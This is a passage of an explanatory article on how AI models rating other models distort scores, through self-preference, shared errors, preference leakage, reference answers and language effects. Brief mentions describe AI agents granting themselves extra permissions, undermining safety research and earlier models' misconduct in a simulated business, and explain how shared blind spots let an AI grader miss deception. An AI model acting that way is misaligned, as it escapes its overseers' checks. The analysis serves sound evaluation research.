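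| Judge and test | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over a substitute's answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, everyday requests | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics (MATH500) | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, factual questions (MMLU) | 53.9% | +2.8 |
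| Qwen2.5 72B, factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The smallest Qwen model was choosing almost at random, and its self-preference disappeared under the control. The larger Qwen models still showed a clear excess of self-preference, which reverses the earlier conclusion that bias is mainly a problem of small models. The 20-point figure for mathematics comes from only 20 incorrect answers, but the result on factual questions is in the same direction.

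On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappears when the control is applied, and the paper's introduction attributes that share to the judges' uncertainty. The abstract can be read to mean that 89.6% remains, but the results support the introduction. The average relative fall is 89.55% across 50 combinations of judge and test, excluding the four for news summaries, and the conclusion says that only 10.4% exceeds the control. A few judges preferred the substitute's answer to their own, so their self-preference counts as falling by more than 100%. If those falls are capped at 100%, the average is 85%. In 28 of all 54 combinations, the excess over the substitute was still statistically significant.

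The test depends on how similar the substitute's answer is to the judge's. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, the substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. Their summaries may have been worse than the reference but better than GPT-4's, which could explain why GPT-4 appeared biased against its own. On factual questions, the judge and the substitute may have given different wrong answers. The judge would then tend to choose the answer that matches its own mistake, whichever model wrote it. The researchers repeated the analysis with substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were consistent but less precise.

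They also checked whether step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference, as Chen, Wei and colleagues had found. With the control, the effect was inconsistent. For Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics, the excess over a substitute rose from 9.4 points without reasoning to 18.9 with it. Reasoning can therefore make a judge favor its own wrong answers less often overall, even if it still treats them differently from another model's.

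### Passing an error without favoring it

Gaps in a model's knowledge often inflate its self-rated accuracy more than favoritism does. The gap that led a model to give a wrong answer can also lead it to mark that answer correct, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues subtract these mistakes because they aren't self-preference, but these mistakes inflate a self-rated accuracy figure just as much as those caused by favoritism.

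A model could give itself a badly inflated score without favoring its own answers. Model A from the earlier example is right 70% of the time and passes half of its wrong answers, so it gives itself 83.6%. Suppose favoritism accounts for a tenth of those wrong passes, roughly the average share that remained in the substitute-author test. Removing it would lower the score to 82.1%, still 12 points too high. That test used choices between two answers, so the share may be different when a model marks single answers.

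Studies of models checking single solutions, or single steps of one, are consistent with this. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked individual steps in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, its lowest rate. It also caught errors least often in its own work. All three models caught errors less often in the stronger models' solutions than in those of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest. Gemini's results could come from favoritism, but the difficulty of the errors may partly explain why it caught so few of its own.

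*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept incorrect solutions when they check their own work. The stronger reasoning models gained the least from checking themselves, which the paper links to the checking they already do while solving a problem. They have corrected most of the errors they can detect by the time they answer, so a second check by the same model has to find errors that the first one missed.

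*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, separates a model's general leniency from any extra leniency toward its own errors. It uses only answers known to be wrong, hides which model wrote them, and compares how often each model accepts its own errors and those of other models. The comparison adjusts for how lenient each model is overall and how convincing each model's errors are. Any remaining difference is specific to a model's own errors, although the paper notes that shared blind spots, and not only style, could cause it.

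The right remedy depends on the cause of the rating error. Hiding the author's name or rewriting answers in a common style can reduce favoritism, but if the rater doesn't know which answer is right, it helps to provide a correct reference answer instead.

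## When another model counts as an independent rater

Developers usually avoid self-rating by having a different model rate the answers, often one from another company. This prevents the rater from favoring its own answers, but it doesn't fully solve the larger problem with self-rating, which is that a model tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. A different model also tends to accept the mistakes that both models would make.

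### What independence requires

A rater is independent of the rated model if, given whether an output is correct, the rater's mistakes are unrelated to the rated model's mistakes. For incorrect outputs this means

P(rater passes the output | it is incorrect and this model wrote it) = P(rater passes the output | it is incorrect)

and the matching equation has to hold for the chance that the rater fails a correct output. An independent rater therefore keeps the same sensitivity and specificity when it marks this model. In a shared error, the rated model gives a wrong answer and the rater, making the same mistake, passes it. Independent models share some errors by coincidence, and dependent ones share more than coincidence would produce.

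A rater that decides by coin toss is independent of every model, but its verdicts are worthless. Overall agreement between two models is a poor measure of their independence, because they agree whenever both are right. If each answers 90% of the questions correctly, both are right on at least 80% of them, so researchers look at the questions they get wrong.

Two models can fail to meet the definition of independence even if they have nothing in common, because some questions are hard for all models. Suppose a test has 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones. The rated model gets 5% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones wrong, so it gives 40 + 100 = 140 wrong answers and its true accuracy is 86%. The rater passes 10% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever model wrote them. It therefore passes 4 + 60 = 64 of the 140 wrong answers, a specificity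 of 0.54. Its specificity would be 0.80 if measured on wrong answers spread evenly over all the questions. If the rater passes every correct answer, the rated accuracy is 92.4%, whereas a specificity of 0.80 would give 88.8%.

A different name or company is therefore weak evidence of independence, and sometimes none. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's text-unicorn with Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer. Each model missed about 22% of the questions on a large multiple-choice test, and on the questions both missed, they chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models are related. If a developer had used one to mark the other, the result would have been very close to self-rating.

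### Routes to the same mistake

Most large models learn from much the same public text, so they can all learn a misconception that many websites repeat. Models may also share errors because developers often build a new model on top of an old one. For example, Meta built an image-handling version of Llama 3.2 on top of its text-only Llama 3.1, and the two gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed.

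Models from different companies can also be related. Many developers train a smaller model on examples written by a stronger one, and the smaller model picks up the stronger model's phrasing and habits, along with some of its errors. If the stronger model later rates the smaller one, it may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, which researchers call preference leakage. This can happen even when the two models have different names, developers and training runs, and hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't prevent it. The problem can be worse if the rater also supplied the rewards during training, since training then favors whatever answers the rater scores highly, including wrong ones.

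A third way a rater can lose independence is through the answer key. Because writing reference answers is slow, a developer may have a model draft them. If that model is the one under test, it will match the key wherever it repeats its earlier answers. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70%, and 300 of the 1,000 reference answers are its own uncorrected answers. If it repeats them, it scores 300 out of 300 on those questions and about 490 out of 700 on the rest, for a rated accuracy of 79%, even though the rater compares every answer with the key correctly. Another model with the same true accuracy would lose points because about 90 of the 300 model-written references are wrong.

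Medicine has long had this problem. Researchers measure the accuracy of a new blood test for heart attacks by comparing its results with the patients' final diagnoses. If the doctors used the blood test in reaching those diagnoses, it will look more accurate than it is, because it is partly being compared with itself. This is called incorporation bias, and the standard precaution is to keep the test results from whoever makes the diagnosis. The equivalent for AI models is to keep the answers of the rated model and its close relatives from whoever writes the answer key.

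The verdicts used to check a rater can also come from related models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) avoided RewardBench 2, a benchmark for checking raters, because models supplied the correct verdicts for several of its categories. For factual questions, the verdicts came from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude. Kohli wanted to test raters from those same two model families, so the benchmark would have compared them with verdicts from their own families.

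### How often models are wrong together

Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models, most of them through records of multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards. From Stanford's HELM leaderboard, they had 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

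One third is too low a baseline, though, because question writers try to make wrong options tempting, and some are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 75% of all errors and the other two attract 15% and 10%, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option 59.5% of the time when both err (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²). We therefore can't tell from the 60% figure how much of the overlap comes from shared training and how much from tempting options. The cause hardly matters for a rated accuracy figure, because a rater that makes the same mistake passes the wrong answer either way.

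The researchers also found that two models from the same company made matching errors more often than unrelated ones, by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face, where a shared base architecture added another 7.6. More accurate models also had more matching errors, even after the analysis accounted for company. On HELM, the fitted formula predicts that about 74% of errors will match for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two average models. A stronger rater therefore makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will coincide with the mistakes of a strong rated model.

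Errors in the answer key may account for some of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. As models improve, such cases could make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

Kim and colleagues then measured how the overlap affects accuracy scores. They used one model's answers as the key, marked the other models against it, and compared the resulting scores with those models' true accuracies. In an invented example, the rater is right on 800 of 1,000 questions, and when both models are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

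| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Both right (marked correct) | 550 | 760 |
| Model right, rater wrong (marked incorrect) | 50 | 140 |
| Both wrong, same answer (marked correct) | 90 | 36 |
| Rated accuracy | 64.0% | 79.6% |

If the models matched on only a third of their joint errors, the weaker model would score exactly 60%, so the extra matching errors add four points to its score. The stronger model loses ten points because the rater marks its right answers wrong when the rater's own answers are wrong. The real raters followed this pattern, inflating the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company or family, and deflating the scores of more accurate ones.

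This set-up is harsher than ordinary model rating. A rater that sees a proposed answer may recognize it as correct even if it wouldn't have found that answer itself, which would reduce the penalty on strong models. It may also accept a wrong answer that it would never have given, because the explanation is convincing. The experiment is good evidence that shared errors favor weaker and related models, but the sizes of the effects it measured don't apply to a rater that judges proposed answers.

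*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes and that raters favored models that resembled them. According to Kim and colleagues, its measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities a model gives to each option as well as its final choice.

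### What a panel of raters adds

If one rater may share the rated model's mistakes, a study can instead take a majority vote among several raters. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are each right more than half the time and err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

Kohli tested the remedy on nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main experiment, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli scored each model's answers 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then calculated the correlation between these scores for every two models. The average correlation was 0.391.

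That correlation can be turned into a number of effective votes. If k raters have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation φ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

With independent raters it would be σ²/k. The panel is therefore worth as much as n independent raters, where

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more raters to the panel hardly helps. A hundred raters with the same average correlation of 0.391 would be equivalent to 2.52 independent votes, and the upper limit for a panel of any size is 1/0.391, or 2.56.

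Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of sentences and on RewardBench, where raters choose between two responses. For each dataset, Kohli used a simulation to estimate how accurate the majority vote would have been if the nine raters had kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently among items with the same correct label and the same level of human disagreement.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single rater | Simulated independent panel |
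|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main experiment) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best single rater is a little unfair to panels, since nobody knows which rater is best without the correct labels. The nine raters' average accuracy in the main experiment was 67.5%, so the panel beat a randomly picked rater by 4.5 points on average. A panel therefore still protects against an unlucky choice of rater, but it doesn't justify confidence in a unanimous verdict, which is what people mostly want from it. All nine raters agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If the raters had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

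Some of these "mistakes" are open to dispute, because Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those that divided people most, and a model that sides with a sizable minority isn't clearly wrong. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. People aren't fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators count as between four and six independent ones.

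Using raters from different companies helped little. The two pairs of raters from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three highest correlations were all between raters from different companies, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best rater from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Asking the raters to reason step by step before answering also lowered the number, to 1.94. Weighting their votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap with independent raters.

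These correlations are between the raters' mistakes. The experiment shows that adding raters can't do much to correct a mistake that most of them share. All nine marked a fixed set of sentences, so it doesn't show how their mistakes relate to those of a tenth model whose answers they might be marking.

Another idea is to use a different kind of rater, such as a "decision model", which gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider) with three inexpensive chat models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. The material included chemistry answers, medical advice, essays and dialogue.

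The decision models were often about as accurate as the chat models and far cheaper. But the chat models usually shared their confident errors, although Rao and Callison-Burch had expected two such different designs to err in different places. When Jev was confident and wrong, the chat models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive chat models also repeated the errors. Passing doubtful cases from a decision model to a chat model saved money, but it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single rater, even with cut-offs chosen using the correct labels.

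The designs may differ less than they appear to, at least for the Decider, which Perplexity made by further training an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8 27B. The human labels also account for some of the overlap in errors. On the essays, the researchers averaged the human scores and rounded halves up, and 46.8% of the averages ended in a half. If one person gave an essay a 3 and another gave it a 4, the label became 4, and every model that answered 3 shared an "error". On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all the chat models gave lower scores on average than people did, which could reflect a human convention that the instructions didn't state. The shared errors still matter to a developer who wants to predict human verdicts, but not all of them are mistakes about what is true.

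### Looking for shared errors without human verdicts

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that raters' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the raters share. Suppose three raters each give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 and all three scored it two points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, with no disagreement between the raters. Telling the cases apart requires evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about how the errors behave.

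Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much can be found with less than full human marking. Two models each decide whether a claim is true. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation ρ of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%, of the time. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap added by the correlation. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces the total to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Making the models somewhat more accurate can therefore reduce shared errors more than making them somewhat more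 diverse.

Those two correlations come from the experiment, which covered 15 open models from five families. The researchers used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's verdicts from its internal activations. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second type of probe, it was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models matters much more than whether they come from different families.

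Gorbett and colleagues find shared errors without labels by using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this share an error. The researchers call the rate at which this happens the consistency floor, because the total rate of shared errors must be at least that high.

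The floor misses every shared error that is consistent. If both models wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller", neither has contradicted itself, and without the correct answer they can't be distinguished from two models that are right. In the researchers' example, two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs and also accept the true one in 6 of those 10. The floor is therefore 6%, and it misses the other 4 errors. After the researchers corrected for the models' habit of answering "yes", the floor accounted for between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset. On the worst dataset, 37% of what two models agreed on was false, but the floor was only 11%. The floor is also least useful for the best raters, because they rarely contradict themselves.

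The floor gives a rate but doesn't identify which of the other agreed claims are false. To find them, the researchers trained a detector on the activations of both models, using shared errors they had already labeled. Tested on the same kind of material, it had an AUROC of 0.82 (where 0.5 is chance). On a dataset it hadn't seen, this fell to about 0.65, and in 67 of 428 cases it did worse than chance. A score based only on how confident the probes were reached 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe, and needed no labels beyond those used to fit the probes. Reading both models together was no better than reading the more informative one alone.

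Neither method helps much with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where one would most expect models to share errors. The floor doesn't apply because the answers don't come in pairs with exactly one true answer. The detector, trained on the other datasets, did barely better than picking claims at random. Of the tenth of agreed claims it ranked most suspicious, 40% were false, compared with 36% of all agreed claims. The experiment used only fixed claims and didn't test one model marking another's answers, where the errors may be even more closely related.

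### Claude Opus 4.7 marks its successor

Shared errors are hard to rule out with a check designed for something else, as one published case shows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports on tests the company ran before releasing the model in May. It includes scores for how well the model follows its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The rater was Claude Opus 4.7, the model's immediate predecessor. The scores measure conduct, such as honesty, avoiding harm and respecting human oversight, rather than accuracy, and there is no answer key, but the same question arises of whether the rater is independent.

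Anthropic picked 40 areas in which the constitution calls for something that a generally well-behaved model might not do. Another model then built conversations around them, about 1,000 for each model under test. The models tested were Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 itself scored each conversation on 15 dimensions, from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment. Opus 4.8 was the best, or statistically tied with the best, on all 15.

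The result is some evidence against simple favoritism. Opus 4.7 also rated its own conversations, and it didn't score itself significantly higher than its successor on any dimension. A general bias toward Claude models couldn't explain the ranking either, since all four are Claude models. Shared blind spots are harder to rule out. If Opus 4.7 misses some subtle way of misleading a user, and Opus 4.8 misleads users in that way, the conversation gets a good score. If all four models do it, all four scores are too high, but the ranking still looks normal.

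Anthropic itself warns that a model that reasons as its grader does may score well for reasons unrelated to the constitution. But it doubts that the rater's biases explain much of Opus 4.8's strong scores, citing a test of self-preference. In that test, a rater read records of an AI agent at work, some of which showed unacceptable behavior, such as the agent giving itself extra permissions. The rater was sometimes told that Claude had produced the record and sometimes that another company's model had. A smaller Claude model had actually produced all of them, so the rater couldn't favor its own work by recognizing it. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias in any of the test's four versions. Opus 4.7, which did the constitution scoring, showed a small but statistically significant bias of at most about 0.4 points on a 10-point scale.

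This test measures the effect of the label well, because only the label changes and the text stays the same. For the same reason, it can't detect a shared error. Suppose Opus 4.7 overlooks a flaw and gives a record 7 where a careful person would give it 4. If it gives 7 both under Claude's name and under another name, the difference is zero and the test finds no bias, though both scores are three points too high. The result isn't evidence for or against Opus 4.7 actually having such a blind spot. Training could also make Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 less independent of each other, since Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 partly on text generated by other models. If Opus 4.7 was one of them, preference leakage is possible.

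The outside evaluations deserve more weight on this point. The nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models from several companies with Petri, an open-source tool that simulates users and scores how a model treats them. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the scoring, and the published scores are their averages. Opus 4.8 scored as the best-behaved publicly available model on nearly all of the six measures, which included deception and flattery. A blind spot peculiar to Claude models would have affected only a third of each score. The three raters are probably still worth fewer than three votes. In Kohli's experiment, older models from the same three companies had correlations of 0.60, 0.59 and 0.52, for which the formula gives 1.4 effective votes, though the task was very different.

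The UK institute also tested an early version of Opus 4.8 in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company. It found no case in which the model tried to undermine safety research unprompted, but it advised caution, partly because the model could tell the tests from real use. Andon Labs, which runs a simulated vending business, found no clear instances of the misconduct it had seen in some earlier models. These evaluators chose their own scenarios, and their results make it less likely that Opus 4.8 behaves well only in its predecessor's judgment, but none of them measured adherence to the constitution. Checking the adherence scores would require people, or raters known to make different mistakes, to rate a sample of the same conversations.

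## How the test material and rating conditions change the score

An independent rater can still give the same model very different scores on two occasions. The score depends on what the model is given, what the rater sees, and which items are on the test. Several recent experiments changed one of these factors and kept the others as constant as possible.

### What the rated model can use

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with two follow-ups in each conversation. They told the models to cite sources for their factual claims and sampled up to five claims from each answer. A rater using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then searched the web and read the cited documents. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the citation was wrong or the document didn't support the claim. For programming, where answers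 rarely cite anything, it checked each whole answer for packages and functions that don't exist.

Two of the models answered both with and without web search. Their hallucination rates were:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning on) | GPT-5.2 (reasoning on) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
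| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Which model hallucinates less depends on whether they can search: GPT-5.2 has the lower average hallucination rate without search, and Claude has the lower rate with it. Search seems to have slightly hurt GPT-5.2 on legal cases and Claude on programming, but those differences are small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2's rate on the legal questions also varied with its reasoning setting, from 46.4% with reasoning off to 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

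The hallucination rates include true claims with invented citations, so they don't measure only false statements. On the research questions, search cut the share of Claude's claims with a bad citation from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. But with search on, the cited source still didn't support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from their search results. The rater could open them, so it checked some claims against text the models couldn't read.

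The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Another model wrote the follow-up questions in response to the earlier answers, so only the first question in each conversation was certain to be the same with and without search. The researchers also left out Google's Gemini models with search because the rater couldn't open the links that Google's search tool returned.

### What the rater sees

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, kept the outputs and the raters the same and changed only what the raters saw. In one example, a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to say. A rater that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it noticed that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per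 square foot.

Three raters judged 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. The raters had a J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.13 to 0.17 when they saw only the claim, and 0.55 to 0.59 when they also saw the document. Some difference was inevitable, since nobody can reliably tell whether an unseen document supports a claim. Without the document, Claude Opus 4.8 was hardly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it cost 10 to 17 times as much.

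Giving a rater more material can also make it worse. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors in 632 sentences from news summaries. People had judged 312 of them correct, so the true accuracy was 49%. The rater saw the summary alone, or together with the original article, a good human-written summary, or both. The last column applies the formula for rated accuracy to the reported rates.

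| What the rater saw besides the summary | Errors caught | Correct sentences passed | Rated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 20% | 13% |
| The article | 84% | 69% | 42% |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 30% | 18% |
| A reference summary | 95% | 15% | 10% |

The accuracy figure varied from 10% to 42% even though the sentences and the rater stayed the same. The reference summary was correct, but it was only one of many acceptable summaries. Kumar and colleagues think the rater marked a true sentence as unsupported whenever the reference left that fact out, and that it relied on the reference even when it also had the article.

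All four figures are too low partly because of the procedure. The rater was asked to list errors in three separate runs, and a complaint in any run counted against a sentence. A small model then decided which sentence each complaint was about. The differences between the rows are more reliable than the figures themselves, and two repeats of the runs with a reference summary gave nearly the same results. However, all the results come from one rater and one dataset.

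A reference answer can make ratings less accurate when it is one of many acceptable answers, but it helps when it is the only one. On short questions with a single right answer, Kumar and colleagues found that J was 0.29 when the rater saw only the question and the answer being rated, 0.70 when they added background text containing the correct answer, and 0.84 when they added the reference answer instead. Some of the reference's advantage is automatic because a correct answer repeats it. But the rater also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference than with the background text.

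Irrelevant material also made the ratings worse. When the rater was given passages from a different question, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no passages and 7.5 with the right ones.

A rater without the material it needs can be too lenient as well as too strict. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 raters give single responses an overall score with no reference, and the scores clustered near the top of the scale. Whether a rater is lenient or strict probably depends on the request. Most fluent responses look good to a rater asked for an overall impression, while a rater asked to list errors will usually find some. A reader who knows only that the rater had no source or reference therefore can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low.

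### References and the rater's own knowledge

A correct reference answer helps a rater most on questions it can't answer itself. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had finance professionals write 160 questions with full solutions, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered the questions, experts marked the 1,200 responses, and five of the six models then marked the same responses.

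On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its agreement with the experts (κ) was 0.46 without a reference answer and 0.59 with a human-written one. On questions it had answered wrongly, agreement was 0.16 without a reference and 0.81 with a human-written one. Giving it its own answer as the reference didn't help on those questions (κ was 0.13). The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B was a better rater with human-written references than GPT-4o was without them.

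A model can write the reference answer, as long as a person checks it. Across the five raters, on questions that GPT-4o could answer, κ was 0.69 with the experts' references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed to be correct, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Using model answers makes references cheaper to produce, but Krumdick and colleagues warn that a rater may favor its own responses more when the reference is its own answer.

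### A new version of the rater

Developers also replace the rater, often because a newer version has come out. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested such replacements on four fixed sets of responses. They compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Going from the smallest Qwen3 to the largest raised the share of correct verdicts from 46.3% to 67.8% on one dataset but left it about the same on another (77.9% and 76.9%). Consecutive MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points, and no rater was best on all four datasets.

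Two versions of a rater can be right equally often and still give the same model different accuracy scores. Suppose a model gets half of its answers right. The old rater passes 95% of the correct answers and fails 75% of the incorrect ones. The new rater passes 75% of the correct answers and fails 95% of the incorrect ones. Both raters give the right verdict 85% of the time, but the model's rated accuracy drops from 60% to 40%. A developer who used the old rater on last month's model and the new rater on this month's could mistake the change of rater for a change in the model. The simplest solution is to have the new rater mark the old outputs as well.

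The program that reads the rater's replies can also affect the score. Yang and colleagues had pairs of raters debate their verdicts, which seemed to raise accuracy by up to 31.7 percentage points. But whenever the program couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for response A. The researchers hadn't saved the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

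### Which items are on the test

The average of several tests can hide very different results. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines four tests of factual accuracy from Google. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on questions that call for web search, 76.4% on questions it had to answer from memory, 69.0% on keeping to a supplied document and 46.1% on questions about images. Its overall score was the average, 68.8%. Claude Opus 4.5's scores varied even more, from 73.2% with search to 30.6% from memory.

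The items explain only part of this spread. Unlike the memory test, the search test gives the model a search tool. The two tests also use different raters, Gemini 2.0 Flash for search and Gemini 2.5 Pro for memory. The image test defines accuracy more strictly, requiring a response to include the essential facts and contradict nothing. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was white instead of black.

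How researchers choose questions can lower scores considerably. For the memory test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models (models anyone can download) all answered wrongly. For the search test, they removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Such filtering keeps a test hard enough to separate strong models, but a score of 30% on it doesn't mean a model gets 70% of ordinary factual questions wrong.

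Filtering can also give equally accurate models different scores. Suppose models C, D and E each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a researcher keeps only the 200 that C got wrong. If D missed 120 of those and E missed 60, C scores 0%, D scores 40% and E scores 70%. The models that share the most mistakes with C lose the most. Cheng and colleagues filtered the memory questions with open-weight models because those models weren't on the leaderboard. The search questions went through filters based on Gemini models, which, if anything, put Gemini at a disadvantage.

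New responses can change the rater's error rates as well. When Cheng and colleagues checked the rater for the image test against people, it passed 64% of the responses that covered the essential facts and failed 83% of those that didn't, if the "positive" class in their results means responses that covered the facts. At those rates, even a model that always covered them would score only 64% for coverage. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.4%, and correcting its score would put it above 100%, so the check can't be used to correct the published scores. The rater may have been more lenient with the leaderboard's responses than with the ones in the check, the cut-off may have differed, or the estimated rates may be imprecise.

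### The same answers in another language

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four chat models score responses with the same content in 23 languages, on a scale from 1 to 5. Professional translators had produced the versions, and people had checked them. Average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages, with Hindi and Hebrew at the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. The four models generally gave higher scores in languages with less text on the web, although models usually perform worse in those languages.

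The chat models received their instructions in the same language as the response, so the language of both changed together. Zhou and colleagues also tested four reward models, which developers mainly use to score responses during training. These received no marking instructions but showed a similar pattern, so the translated instructions can't fully explain it. Raters also tended to give higher scores to text that was less predictable to them, but language still made a difference after the researchers accounted for this.

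The usual check on a rater, whether it picks the better of two responses, can miss differences in how it scores across languages. The raters Zhou and colleagues tested mostly picked the better response in every language, often more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers set one pass mark for all languages, the share of responses that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. For example, one reward model correctly ranked two responses to the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" in both English and Ukrainian. Yet it gave the worse response −4.51 in English, which failed, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, which passed.

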